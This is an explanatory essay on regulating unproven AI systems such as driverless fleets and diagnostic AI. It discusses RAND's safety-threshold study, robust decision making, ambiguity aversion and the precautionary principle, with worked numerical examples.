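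They ran the policies through 500 futures. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what users of their model can vary:

- how much people would drive without the new cars, and how much more they would drive with them;
- how quickly conventional cars get safer;
- when driverless cars arrive and how widely they spread;
- how safe they are at launch, how fast they improve, and whether cars already on the road can be upgraded.

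The 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter policies in every future over the long term, and in most futures over the short term. (Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the study's phrase "nearly all conditions.") RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the difference with two scenarios.

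| | Launch when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | by 2035 | nearly perfect from launch |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The gap of 520,000 lives equals about 14 years of American road deaths at the 2025 rate. Most of it comes from the 20-year head start in replacing human drivers. The early cars also improve sooner, but only by about five years.

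A rough calculation shows how much the head start matters. It assumes that the cars' share of traffic rises in a straight line, that without them human drivers would kill the same number of people every year, and that the early cars improve steadily until 2035. Under these assumptions, the late launch saves 51% as many lives as the early one, close to the 53% in RAND's figures. To catch up by 2070, the late cars would have to reach 80% of driving in less than two years.

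Kalra herself thought the right safety threshold for allowing the cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She didn't conclude that regulators should allow them as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and lead to "potentially the greatest loss of life over time," even if the car involved was relatively safe.

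RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle developer, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report, which was peer reviewed and paid for by gifts from RAND's supporters and its own income. The family connection is a reason to check the report's assumptions carefully, and RAND's online tool, *Enemy of Good* (2017), helps by letting anyone enter their own.

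### How would a regulator know that a car is 10% safer?

The policies all assume that a regulator can tell when a car has reached the threshold, but the regulator doesn't know how safe an unproven car is. In the model, the user enters the car's safety. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for measuring whether a car was safer than a human driver, and Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) noted that there was no standard way even to define safety for automated vehicles.

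The most permissive threshold is also the hardest to verify. By the method Kalra and Paddock had used a year earlier, a fleet 10% safer than human drivers would need to drive roughly 50 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it with data on deaths. A fleet 75% safer would have about the same chance after 578 million miles, because it would probably have had no more than two deaths by then. So a regulator can't apply the 10% policy as written. She would have to approve cars on partial evidence, and some would turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers.

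Starting with a more dangerous car has little effect on the long-term result. Under the same rough assumptions, a car that was 50% more dangerous than human drivers in 2020 but became 90% safer by 2035 would save only 2% fewer lives by 2070 than one that started out 10% safer. Few people would own the early cars, so their mistakes would be a small part of the total. But if the cars never got beyond 10% safer, an early launch would save only about a ninth as many lives. The study's conclusion therefore depends much more on how the cars improve than on how safe they are at launch. Anyone who cites it in favor of early deployment needs evidence that the particular system's faults will be found and fixed.

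The model's inputs also don't include a fault that affects every car on the same day. A user could enter a worse crash rate, but under all three policies, the cars that go on sale are already safer than human drivers. The agreement among the 500 futures is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because running thousands more without such a fault wouldn't reveal the danger. Lempert and colleagues warn that RDM is most likely to go wrong when its futures aren't varied enough.

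Still, a fault would have to kill more than half a million people to cancel the advantage in RAND's published example. A bad update that killed several thousand in one morning would be a national disaster, but the deaths would be far below that number. It could do more harm indirectly if the country then banned the cars for decades. Kalra's warning about backlash applies more strongly to such a disaster than to a single crash.

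### What has happened since 2017

RAND argued that driverless cars would improve slowly until they were in widespread use, because small test fleets with safety drivers couldn't collect enough miles. Waymo's record suggests that this was too pessimistic. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, so it has passed the 75% threshold on injuries. Its cars are still a tiny part of traffic, and those miles are less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year.

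In RAND's second scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for a nearly perfect car. If that car were ready in 2026 instead and spread over 30 years, as the later cars do in that scenario, the straight-line calculation gives almost the same number of lives saved by 2070 as a launch in 2020. Waiting six years for a much safer car that people adopt more quickly may therefore make little difference to the number of lives saved, whereas the lives lost during a 20-year wait are very hard to make up.

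But Waymo reached that level while carrying passengers on public roads, so a rule that banned public service until the cars were 75% safer would have stopped some of the driving that produced the record. Waymo's experience is evidence against the claim that cars need mass adoption to improve, but it doesn't show that they can improve as much without any public use.

It also suggests a policy that Kalra and Groves's three thresholds leave out. RAND imagined private buyers gradually trading in their old cars, but Waymo runs a fleet of a few thousand taxis, which it can update or take off the road itself. A regulator could allow a fleet like that at a modest level of safety and require much stronger evidence before allowing millions of cars. RDM's step of revising and retesting a policy is meant to produce such alternatives.

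### Can a decision-maker really do without probabilities?

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) turn the search for robust policies into a general rule for rational choice, which they call *robust satisficing*. They propose it as an alternative to maximizing expected value when probabilities are too uncertain. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that would achieve it in the widest range of circumstances.

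The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad think the rule has real appeal. A policy that is best under one probability estimate may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well.

Their main worry is how to measure a "wide range." Suppose the city's analysts list one future in which the new fleet works well and ten in which it has a flaw, such as one that appears in floods or one that appears in snow. Deployment fails in ten futures out of eleven. If the analysts treat all the flaws as a single future, deployment fails in one out of two, though the fleet is the same. Counting futures equally works much like giving each one the same probability, so the rule may bring back the probabilities it was supposed to avoid.

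Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible defense in which analysts count probability estimates instead of futures, and prefer the policy that does well according to most of the reasonable ones. If the evidence is too thin for any single estimate to be correct, counting the estimates doesn't assign each one a probability of being correct. But RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct estimate exists but nobody has found it. The defense also doesn't help analysts who count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

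They find that voting theory gives a better argument for accepting an option that is "good enough." Imagine that each reasonable probability estimate has one vote. Deploying a driverless fleet beats keeping human drivers on 60% of the estimates, but the city can choose between two nearly identical versions of the fleet. If each estimate votes only for its favorite option, the two versions may get 30% each, and human drivers win with 40%. If each estimate can approve every option that is good enough, the two versions no longer split the vote.

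This argument also counts against defining "good enough" by regret, as RDM analysts usually do. Suppose a second company offers the city a fleet built on the opposite assumption about how pedestrians behave around driverless cars. This second fleet would kill 110 people a year if the new fleet is good, and 70 if the new fleet is flawed. If the city can only take one option for all its traffic, the largest regrets are now 60 for the new fleet, 60 for the second fleet and 50 for human drivers. Minimax regret favored the new fleet before the second company's offer but now favors human drivers, even though the city turns that offer down.

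Mogensen and Thorstad would rather use a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes. If the planet became uninhabitable and no available policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. But whoever sets the threshold has a lot of power over the decision. If the city accepts up to 110 deaths a year, human drivers meet the limit whether or not the new fleet has a flaw, while the fleet meets it only if it has no flaw. If the limit is 70, the fleet still meets it if it has no flaw, but human drivers never do.

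### A rival to expected value, or a shortcut to it?

Someone who believes in maximizing expected value can still use robust decision making (RDM). *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues this by separating what makes a decision right from the procedure for reaching it. The right policy may be the one with the best expected result, but an institution that tries to calculate expected results directly can easily get them wrong. A detailed probability model is expensive to build and may overfit a small amount of data, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one when the uncertainty is deep. The paper's example is a project to protect London from flooding until 2100. A wall that is too low leaves the city exposed, one that is too high wastes billions of pounds, and climate models can't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead.

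On this view, RDM is a practical shortcut, and whether it works is an empirical question. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is very little evidence, because researchers developed these methods recently and the decisions they are meant for will take decades to play out. But RDM is easier to defend as a shortcut than robust satisficing is as a basic rule of rationality, since a shortcut doesn't have to give the right answer every time.

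It also fits the way RDM treats probabilities in practice. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In the city, the two engineers who put the chance of a flaw at 5% and 60% don't need to settle their argument, because both figures are below 62.5%. (At 60%, full deployment saves only two lives a year, so the second engineer might still prefer a smaller launch.)

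### Who chooses the futures

The method works only if somebody thinks of the futures that matter. A company's analysts may leave out a flaw that would embarrass their employer, and opponents of the fleet may fill the list of futures with far-fetched disasters. Lempert and colleagues want people with different views to suggest futures and policies, while the computer searches for cases that contradict a favored conclusion. The city could let both the company and its critics add futures, and publish which ones change the result. That would make it harder for either side to win by controlling the list, though the list would still be incomplete.

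A fair list of scenarios will be harder to draw up for general-purpose AI than for cars, because experts disagree about which disasters are possible. Analysts would have to vary the structure of their model as well as numbers such as the crash rate. Lempert and colleagues say that varying the structure is harder to automate but often vital.

When a small change in a probability reverses the decision, as it does for the rival fleet, simulating more futures may only clarify the disagreement. The city can use RDM to see that its decision depends on that probability and to find safeguards that would make it matter less, such as a small launch or a way to shut down every car at once. Without such a safeguard, the city still has to decide how much weight to give a danger whose probability nobody knows.

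## Ambiguity aversion: should unknown odds count against a system

A 20% chance of a hidden flaw gives the new fleet 66 expected deaths a year, whether the 20% comes from a long record of similar fleets or is only the midpoint of expert guesses. Someone who prefers a fleet whose odds are known from a long record is showing *ambiguity aversion*. If that preference is reasonable, an unproven system should have to offer a larger expected benefit than a proven one before the city accepts it.

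### Ellsberg's urns

The standard evidence for ambiguity aversion comes from two thought experiments in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). In the first, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You win $100 if you draw a ball of the winning color. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn when the winning color was red, and also when it was black. The first choice suggests they expected fewer than 50 red balls in the unknown urn, and the second suggests they expected fewer than 50 black ones, which can't both be true because the urn holds 100 balls.

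The second experiment uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an unknown ratio.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If *r*, *b* and *y* are their probabilities for the three colors, the first choice implies that *r* > *b*. The second implies that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore that *b* > *r*, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

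The second pair of bets is the first pair with a $100 prize for yellow added to each side. Savage, the statistician behind minimax regret, held that a payoff shared by both options shouldn't affect the choice between them. He called this the *sure-thing principle*. Ellsberg gave people time to reflect, and some, including Savage himself, kept their choices even after they saw the conflict with the principle. Ellsberg considered the minority who preferred unknown odds just as reasonable, and he didn't claim that everyone should avoid such odds.

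### Three formal models

The simplest cautious rule is maximin, which scores an option *a* by its worst result in any possible state of the world *s*:

V(*a*) = min u(*a*, *s*), over every state *s*.

Here u measures how good a result is, and in the city example it can be the number of deaths with a minus sign. Under maximin, the city would keep its human drivers. But maximin can't explain Ellsberg's results, because it ranks all the bets in the table equally, since each pays $0 at worst.

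Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a less extreme rule. The decision-maker has a set *C* of probabilities instead of a single one. She works out the expected result of an option under each probability in the set, and scores the option by the lowest:

V(*a*) = min Eₚ[u(*a*)], over every *p* in *C*.

This *maxmin expected utility* rule fits the common choices. In the table, the lowest possible probability of winning is 1/3 for "red" and 0 for "black", and it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

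In the city, let *p* be the chance that the new fleet has the flaw. Its expected toll is

50(1 − *p*) + 130*p* = 50 + 80*p*,

which reaches 100 when *p* = 0.625. Suppose an official is sure only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The expected toll is then between 58 and 82, and since even 82 is below 100, she should deploy. If her range runs from 0.1 to 0.7, the worst expected toll is 106, so she should wait.

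Only the pessimistic end of the range matters. An official who thinks *p* could be anywhere from 0 to 0.63 must wait because the expected toll could be as high as 100.4, even though it could also be as low as 50. A second official, who is sure that *p* is between 0.60 and 0.62, should deploy, even though she expects to save at most two lives a year. It is hard to believe that the second official has the better case for deployment.

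The set *C* is also hard to interpret. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, those choices determine *C* uniquely. But a wide set might mean that she has little evidence or that she is very cautious, and we can't tell which from her choices alone.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, tried to separate the two. In their model, the decision-maker also has a view about how credible each probability is, written μ(*p*). She works out the expected result under each *p*, adjusts it with a function φ, and averages the adjusted results:

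V(*a*) = Σ μ(*p*) φ(Eₚ[u(*a*)]), summed over every *p*.

The weights μ describe her beliefs, and the shape of φ describes her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she ignores ambiguity and acts on the average probability. If it bends downward, bad possibilities count for more than good ones.

For example, φ could square each expected toll and count the square as a loss. Suppose the official thinks *p* is either 0.1 or 0.4, and finds the two equally credible. The expected tolls are 58 and 82, and the average of their squares is 5,044, which is about 71 squared. So she should treat the fleet like one with a known expected toll of 71. The plain average is 70, so ambiguity adds the equivalent of one death a year. The table shows the toll that each rule assigns to the fleet, compared with 100 for human drivers. The first two rows assume that *p* is at one end of its range or the other,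 and that both are equally credible.

| Rule | *p* from 0.1 to 0.4 | *p* from 0.1 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 70 | 82 |
| Smooth model, with squares | 71 | 85 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 82 | 106 |
| Maximin | 130 | 130 |

A moderate dislike of ambiguity therefore makes little difference to a decision this lopsided. It matters more for the rival fleet, which would kill either 50 people or 1,000. If the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the expected toll is 97.5 deaths, slightly better than human drivers. Under the smooth model with squares, it counts as about 105, slightly worse.

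*A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) uses two thought experiments to question whether the model separates beliefs from attitudes. The model's creators reply that these examples don't threaten its foundations. Either way, the city would still have to choose φ, and the crash data can't determine how curved it should be.

Ellsberg's own rule was a compromise. It takes the expected result under the best estimate, takes the worst result in the range, and weights the two by how much confidence the decision-maker has in the estimate. If the city's best estimate is 20% but its range runs to 70%, the fleet scores

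66*c* + 106(1 − *c*),

where *c* is the city's confidence, from 0 to 1. This is below 100 whenever *c* is above 0.15. The city would have to distrust its experts almost completely before ambiguity alone justified waiting.

### The case for treating unknown odds differently

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) use the question "Are all cydophines abordites?", whose nouns they made up, to show how odd it can be to insist on a probability. Someone who follows Savage's axioms must act as if she had one, say 72.3%, for a question she doesn't understand. Gilboa and colleagues argue that admitting ignorance is more rational than picking a number and treating it as knowledge. In their view, consistency isn't enough for rationality, because a person can consistently believe, against all the evidence, that smoking is harmless.

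Gilboa and colleagues give an example close to the city's problem. A health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine would prevent deaths from a virus but might cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either probability. She will have to face bereaved parents whatever she decides. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for her to make up probabilities and act on them. She could follow the usual practice unless she has good reason to depart from it, or she could prepare for the worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational. Following the usual practice can give a respectable excuse for bias toward the status quo, and preparing for the worst case violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

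This is a good argument against false precision, but the official still has to choose, even if she won't name a probability. If the city keeps its human drivers to minimize deaths, it is acting as if the chance of a flaw were above 62.5%. Officials who think the chance is much lower need another reason to wait.

### Reversed plans and refused information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices lead to absurd behavior when people make a series of decisions and learn along the way. The following example adapts one from their earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), to Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones.

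A woman draws a ball, without looking at it, from an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. She will win $100 if the ball is yellow, and she can choose either red or black as a second winning color. She plans to choose black, because "black or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance of winning. Then someone tells her that the ball isn't yellow. The chance that it is red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is black is between 0 and 2/3. She switches to red because it has the better worst case. She would have won with yellow anyway, so she has ended up with "red or yellow", the bet she had rejected.

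If she doesn't foresee the switch, she can waste money. Suppose the default second color is red and she can pay $1 for the right to change it. She pays, because she plans to choose black, and then chooses red after all. If she does foresee the switch, she will prefer not to hear whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free.

The same thing can happen with a safety test. Suppose the city has good evidence that the new fleet has a 40% chance of the flaw. The expected toll is 82, so the city plans to deploy. A laboratory then offers a free scan of the software. The scan flags either 75% of flawed fleets and 25% of sound ones, or the other way round, and nobody knows which. Whether or not the scan flags the fleet, the chance of a flaw is then either 67% or 18%, depending on how the scan works. The worst expected toll is now 103 whatever the result, so a city that follows maxmin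 expected utility will ban the fleet. If it foresees this, it will turn down the scan. A city that considered both possibilities for how the scan works equally likely would stay at 40% and deploy as planned.

The woman could avoid all this by sticking to her plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that her choices would then depend on money she can't get back. Suppose she starts with no prize for yellow and can buy one for $30. If she buys it, her plan is to bet on black as well, and if she doesn't, to bet on red. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, she can't recover the $30 if she spent it, and she faces the same two bets either way. Yet under her plan, she chooses differently depending on whether she spent it.

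The economist Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the only irrational part of this is wasting the $1. A person might want to respond to ambiguity as she sees fit, carry out her earlier plans, and ignore possibilities already ruled out. She can't always do all three, but she can reasonably decide which one to give up. He argues that she turns down information because it would lead her to abandon a plan she still prefers, much as a smoker might flush away his cigarettes, and not because she dislikes information. If she could commit to black in advance, the information would do her no harm.

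A regulator can often commit itself in advance. The city could announce before the scan that it will deploy unless the result pushes its best estimate above 62.5%. That would remove the reason to refuse the test, but the city would have to give up the worst-case rule once the result came in.

Siniscalchi's defense is more convincing for private bets than for public safety. He treats attitudes to ambiguity as a matter of taste, and a woman whose taste loses her winnings harms only herself. If the city bans the fleet after an uninformative scan, it gives up saving an expected 18 lives a year, and the residents who die had no part in choosing its attitude to ambiguity.

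### When somebody else sets the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a simpler explanation of Ellsberg's results. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet with unknown odds often knows more about the odds than you do, and may have arranged them in her own favor. Avoiding such bets is a sensible habit, and people may apply it even to urns that nobody has rigged. Ellsberg noted that anyone free to choose the winning color could toss a coin for it. That gives an exactly 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, even if someone has rigged it.

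The city has no such coin. The company built the fleet, chose where to test it and knows which results it left out. If it could easily answer a question about wet roads but doesn't, the city should suspect that the answer is bad. The silence is evidence of a flaw, so it should raise the city's estimate of the risk even if the city isn't averse to ambiguity. Silence about something that nobody could yet know is much weaker evidence.

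### The status quo can be ambiguous too

Ambiguity aversion favors waiting only if the odds are better known for the status quo than for the new system. That is roughly true of road deaths, which the authorities have counted for decades, but it may not be true of medicine. Suppose a hospital has never checked how many patients die because its doctors miss a diagnosis, and the number could be anywhere from 20 to 60 a year. Careful trials of a diagnostic AI suggest that with its help the number would be between 42 and 48. Maxmin expected utility favors the AI, because its worst case is 48 deaths rather than 60. But if the middle of each range is the best estimate, there would be 45 deaths a year with the AI and 40 without it, so ambiguity aversion would support deploying a system that is probably worse.

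The health economists Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt reached a similar result in a 2013 theoretical paper. In their model, ambiguity about whether a patient is ill makes an ambiguity-averse doctor more willing to treat, while ambiguity about what the treatment does makes her less willing.

People seem to notice the ambiguity of acting more than the ambiguity of doing nothing. In 1990, the psychologists Ritov and Baron asked people whether they would vaccinate a hypothetical child when the vaccine could kill. Many refused even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child than the vaccine was. People were more reluctant when told that the vaccine killed only children in a particular risk group and that no test could show whether the child was in it, even though the overall chance of death was the same. A similar risk group for the disease did not change their answers, although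 people consistently averse to ambiguity should have become more willing to vaccinate.

### Ambiguity, algorithms and inaction

The vaccine experiment mixes ambiguity aversion with *omission bias*, a preference for harm from inaction over harm from action. People with omission bias may refuse a vaccine even when they know every probability. To test for ambiguity aversion alone, researchers have to keep the action the same and vary only how well people know the odds.

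Ambiguity aversion can be weaker than Ellsberg's examples suggest. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with a known number of red balls and an unknown mix of black and white ones. They looked for the chance of drawing red at which people were indifferent between betting on red and betting on a color with unknown odds. Assuming that people treat black and white as equally likely predicted their choices better than the cautious rules did, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. Small bets on colored balls may be a poor guide to medical decisions, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone strongly dislikes unknown odds.

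Distrust of algorithms is also distinct from ambiguity aversion. In 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported offering American business students a free assessment of their stress. Of those told that a doctor would do it, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those told that a computer would. The researchers told both groups that the assessment was 82 to 85% accurate, so unknown odds can't easily explain the gap. One of their explanations is that people think a machine will overlook what is unusual about them.

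Experience with an algorithm can make distrust worse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Seeing it make mistakes put them off. Ambiguity aversion alone would predict that they would rely on it more, because watching it gave them better information about the odds.

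These differences matter to a regulator who faces public opposition to a new system. If people object because they don't know the odds, publishing better crash data should help. Data may do little for people who distrust machines, and seeing every error may put them off further. If people mainly object to causing harm by acting, better estimates won't settle the argument, because it is about ethics.

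### Ambiguity can block the trials that would remove it

A trial of an unproven system is also ambiguous, so a city that judges each step separately may refuse it. Suppose the official whose range for *p* runs from 0.1 to 0.7 considers letting the new fleet do 2% of the city's driving for a year. Human drivers would cause 2 deaths over that distance, and at the top of her range the fleet would cause an expected 2.12. Under maxmin expected utility, she would refuse the trial because of the additional 0.12 expected deaths.

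That calculation leaves out what she would learn from the trial. A trial with no deaths is about five times as likely if the fleet is sound as if it is flawed, so that result would lower her highest estimate of the chance of a flaw from 70% to 32%. The worst expected toll of full deployment would then be 76 deaths, low enough for her to deploy. Even if the chance of a flaw before the trial really is 70%, a policy of deploying after a trial with no deaths would save an expected 4 lives in the following year. An ambiguity-averse official who counts these later benefits should approve the trial.

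But some ranges are too wide for a trial like this to help. If the official's range runs up to 95%, a clean trial lowers the top only to 79%, and she still has to wait. If her range includes 100%, no number of safe miles will satisfy her, because a probability of 100% stays at 100% whatever she observes. Before a trial begins, the city should ask whether any result could change its decision, because if none could, its caution amounts to a permanent ban.

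### One fault in every copy

Ambiguity about a fleet also adds up differently from ambiguity about human drivers. Suppose a city has 10,000 drivers, and each has a separate 20% chance of a bad habit that makes them 2.6 times as dangerous as the others. If none of them had the habit, they would kill 50 people a year, and if all of them did, they would kill 130. About 2,000 will have it, give or take 40, so the expected toll is very close to 66. The city can estimate the toll closely without knowing which drivers have the habit, because the good and bad surprises cancel out.

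The new fleet has the same 20% chance of a flaw and the same average toll. But all of its cars run the same software, so either every car has the flaw or none does. The expected toll is either 50 or 130, and putting more cars on the road doesn't bring it closer to the average of 66. The city could estimate how common the bad habit is by checking 500 drivers, but inspecting the software in 500 cars reveals no more about the flaw than inspecting it in one. If other cities buy the same fleet, their results will all be good or all be bad. Hospitals that use the same diagnostic model may likewise all miss the same disease.

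The city can restore some of the averaging by using more than one company. Suppose two companies each take half the traffic, and each fleet has a separate 20% chance of a flaw as serious as the new fleet's. The city then has a 64% chance of 50 expected deaths a year, a 32% chance of 90, and a 4% chance of 130. The average is still 66, but the chance of the worst case falls from 20% to 4%. The city can also compare the two fleets, and if one does badly, it still has the other to fall back on. Using two companies helps much less if both buy their software from the same supplier or train it on the same data.

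Shared faults are a reason for caution even when the odds are well known. If the city had firm evidence that exactly one fleet in five is flawed, its own fleet would still succeed or fail as a whole. Someone who cares only about expected deaths would treat the single fleet and the 10,000 drivers alike. She would have reason to be stricter with the fleet only if she also counted the effects of a concentrated disaster, such as overwhelmed hospitals or a long ban on safer cars.

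## The precautionary principle when waiting is also dangerous

Regulators who can't measure a danger often turn to the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules under which possible serious harm justifies restraint even if it is unproven. West Germany built its environmental policy on an early form in the mid-1970s, and versions now appear in at least fourteen international documents. Supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late for many of the victims.

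With asbestos, waiting meant letting a dangerous product stay in use. It is less obvious what precaution requires in the city example, because waiting there means keeping human drivers who kill 100 people a year.

### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

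The same idea applies to AI. A city that doesn't know whether its new fleet has a flaw should still collect crash reports. A hospital should have doctors check MAI-DxO's diagnoses even though nobody has shown that it makes dangerous mistakes with real patients. The developer of a general-purpose system should test whether it could help someone attack a power grid, even if experts disagree about how likely that is.

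The Rio version of the precautionary principle also applies to the harm from waiting. Human driving already does serious and irreversible damage, so doubt about whether the self-driving fleet would reduce that damage isn't by itself a reason to keep the fleet off the road.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the principle in 1998 at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It applies to any threat to human health or the environment, and it requires "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" to carry the burden of proof. Waymo could probably meet that burden for injuries on the streets it already serves, but not yet for deaths. Microsoft would have to show that MAI-DxO helps real patients. It is unclear what the developer of a general-purpose system would have to prove, because nobody can list everything the system might do. *The Lack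 of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* objects that the Wingspread wording does not specify what counts as a threat or how much precaution is too much.

The strictest version of the principle concerns catastrophes. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a formulation under which an activity "should be phased out or significantly restricted" if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe, regardless of the probability. This rule probably wouldn't apply to MAI-DxO, since its mistakes would mostly harm patients one at a time. A driverless fleet is a borderline case, because a bad update could plausibly kill 1,000 people in a city, and people may disagree about whether that is a catastrophe. The rule would apply to a very capable general-purpose system if it could plausibly help somebody build a biological weapon, however many lives it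 might save through medical research.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts mild versions like Rio's. He considers them truisms, but useful ones, since nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 survey wanted no costly action on global warming until we were sure it was a problem. He objects to strong versions, which require strict regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence. He argues that they give no guidance because they forbid every option, including doing nothing.

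In the city, a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids the new fleet because it might kill 130 people a year. But it forbids banning the fleet too, because that would leave the city with human drivers, who kill 100 a year. It also forbids allowing the fleet in only half the city, since some people would then face each danger.

Sunstein finds the same problem in many areas. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested drugs but denies other patients drugs that would have helped them, a harm known as the "drug lag". A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water may make the water so expensive that people dig private wells, which can contain even more arsenic.

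He thinks the principle seems to be a clear guide only because people look at some risks and ignore the rest. They mind losses from a change more than missing its benefits, and they worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones. People used to 100 road deaths a year in their city may not think of those deaths as a risk of banning the fleet.

A defender could reply that precaution is a kind of insurance, but banning the fleet would be poor insurance. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. Most people accept the certain loss, even though the gamble would cost them only $19.80 on average. With a ban, the city would accept 100 certain deaths to avoid a gamble with an expected toll of 66, which is like paying $30 to avoid the $19.80 gamble. The worst case it would avoid, 130 deaths, is only 30% worse than the certain toll.

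In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes the critics' dilemma that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. He also explains why some popular replies fail. One is to ignore any danger that falls below a minimum standard of evidence. This doesn't help when the dangers of the precaution also meet the standard, as deaths from human driving do when the precaution is to delay self-driving cars. Another reply is to consider only the danger that prompted the precaution. Giving antibiotics to surgery patients would then count as a precaution against infection even if it also breeds resistant bacteria, but Steel sees no good reason to leave resistance out of the decision.

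### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle. It uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only under four conditions he adapted from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them, and the table shows how they apply to two systems.

The first case is the city's new fleet. The second is an imaginary AI system that would run the city's water treatment plant at night, so that engineers no longer had to work night shifts. Suppose the engineers have never had a serious accident, but the AI could poison thousands of people if it added the wrong dose of a chemical.

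| Condition | New fleet | Water plant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities | Met if the experts' 20% is mostly a guess | Met |
| Decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees | Not met: the gain could be 50 lives a year | Met: the gain is fewer night shifts |
| The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the safe option doesn't | Not met: the safe option kills 100 people a year | Met |
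| The dangers are realistic | Met | Met |

The principle therefore doesn't justify banning the fleet. A ban, which maximin recommends, would guarantee that no more than 100 people a year die, but a city can't be indifferent to whether the toll is 100 or 50. Aldred suggested in 2013 that the condition about gains holds when an outcome is so bad that no benefit could make up for it. That might be true of human extinction, but 130 road deaths are the same kind of harm as 100. The rival fleet could kill 1,000 people, which is much worse, but by banning it the city would still give up a likely gain of 50 lives a year.

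Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply, and the city has to compare the dangers on both sides in some other way. That comparison may still favor deploying neither fleet.

At the water plant, all four conditions hold, and the engineers would lose some sleep if the city refused the AI. But the result would change if tired engineers were already making dangerous dosing mistakes, because the AI would then offer safety as well as convenience. Developers have an obvious reason to claim this, so the city should ask for evidence of the mistakes before accepting it.

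Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Minimax regret would also reject the water plant AI, since wrongly refusing it would mean staffing a few night shifts, while wrongly accepting it could poison thousands. Many other rules would reject it too, so the case provides little guidance for harder ones, where the rules give different answers. That is a fair criticism of Gardiner's principle as a general theory of precaution. But easy cases are still worth identifying, because a company that expects to profit from a convenient product may not find them easy.

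### Steel's test for a precaution

Steel's own version has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution should follow. He requires the precaution to be proportionate, which he defines by two rules. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes this test. Steel suggests setting a safety target and then requiring as little evidence of danger as consistency allows.

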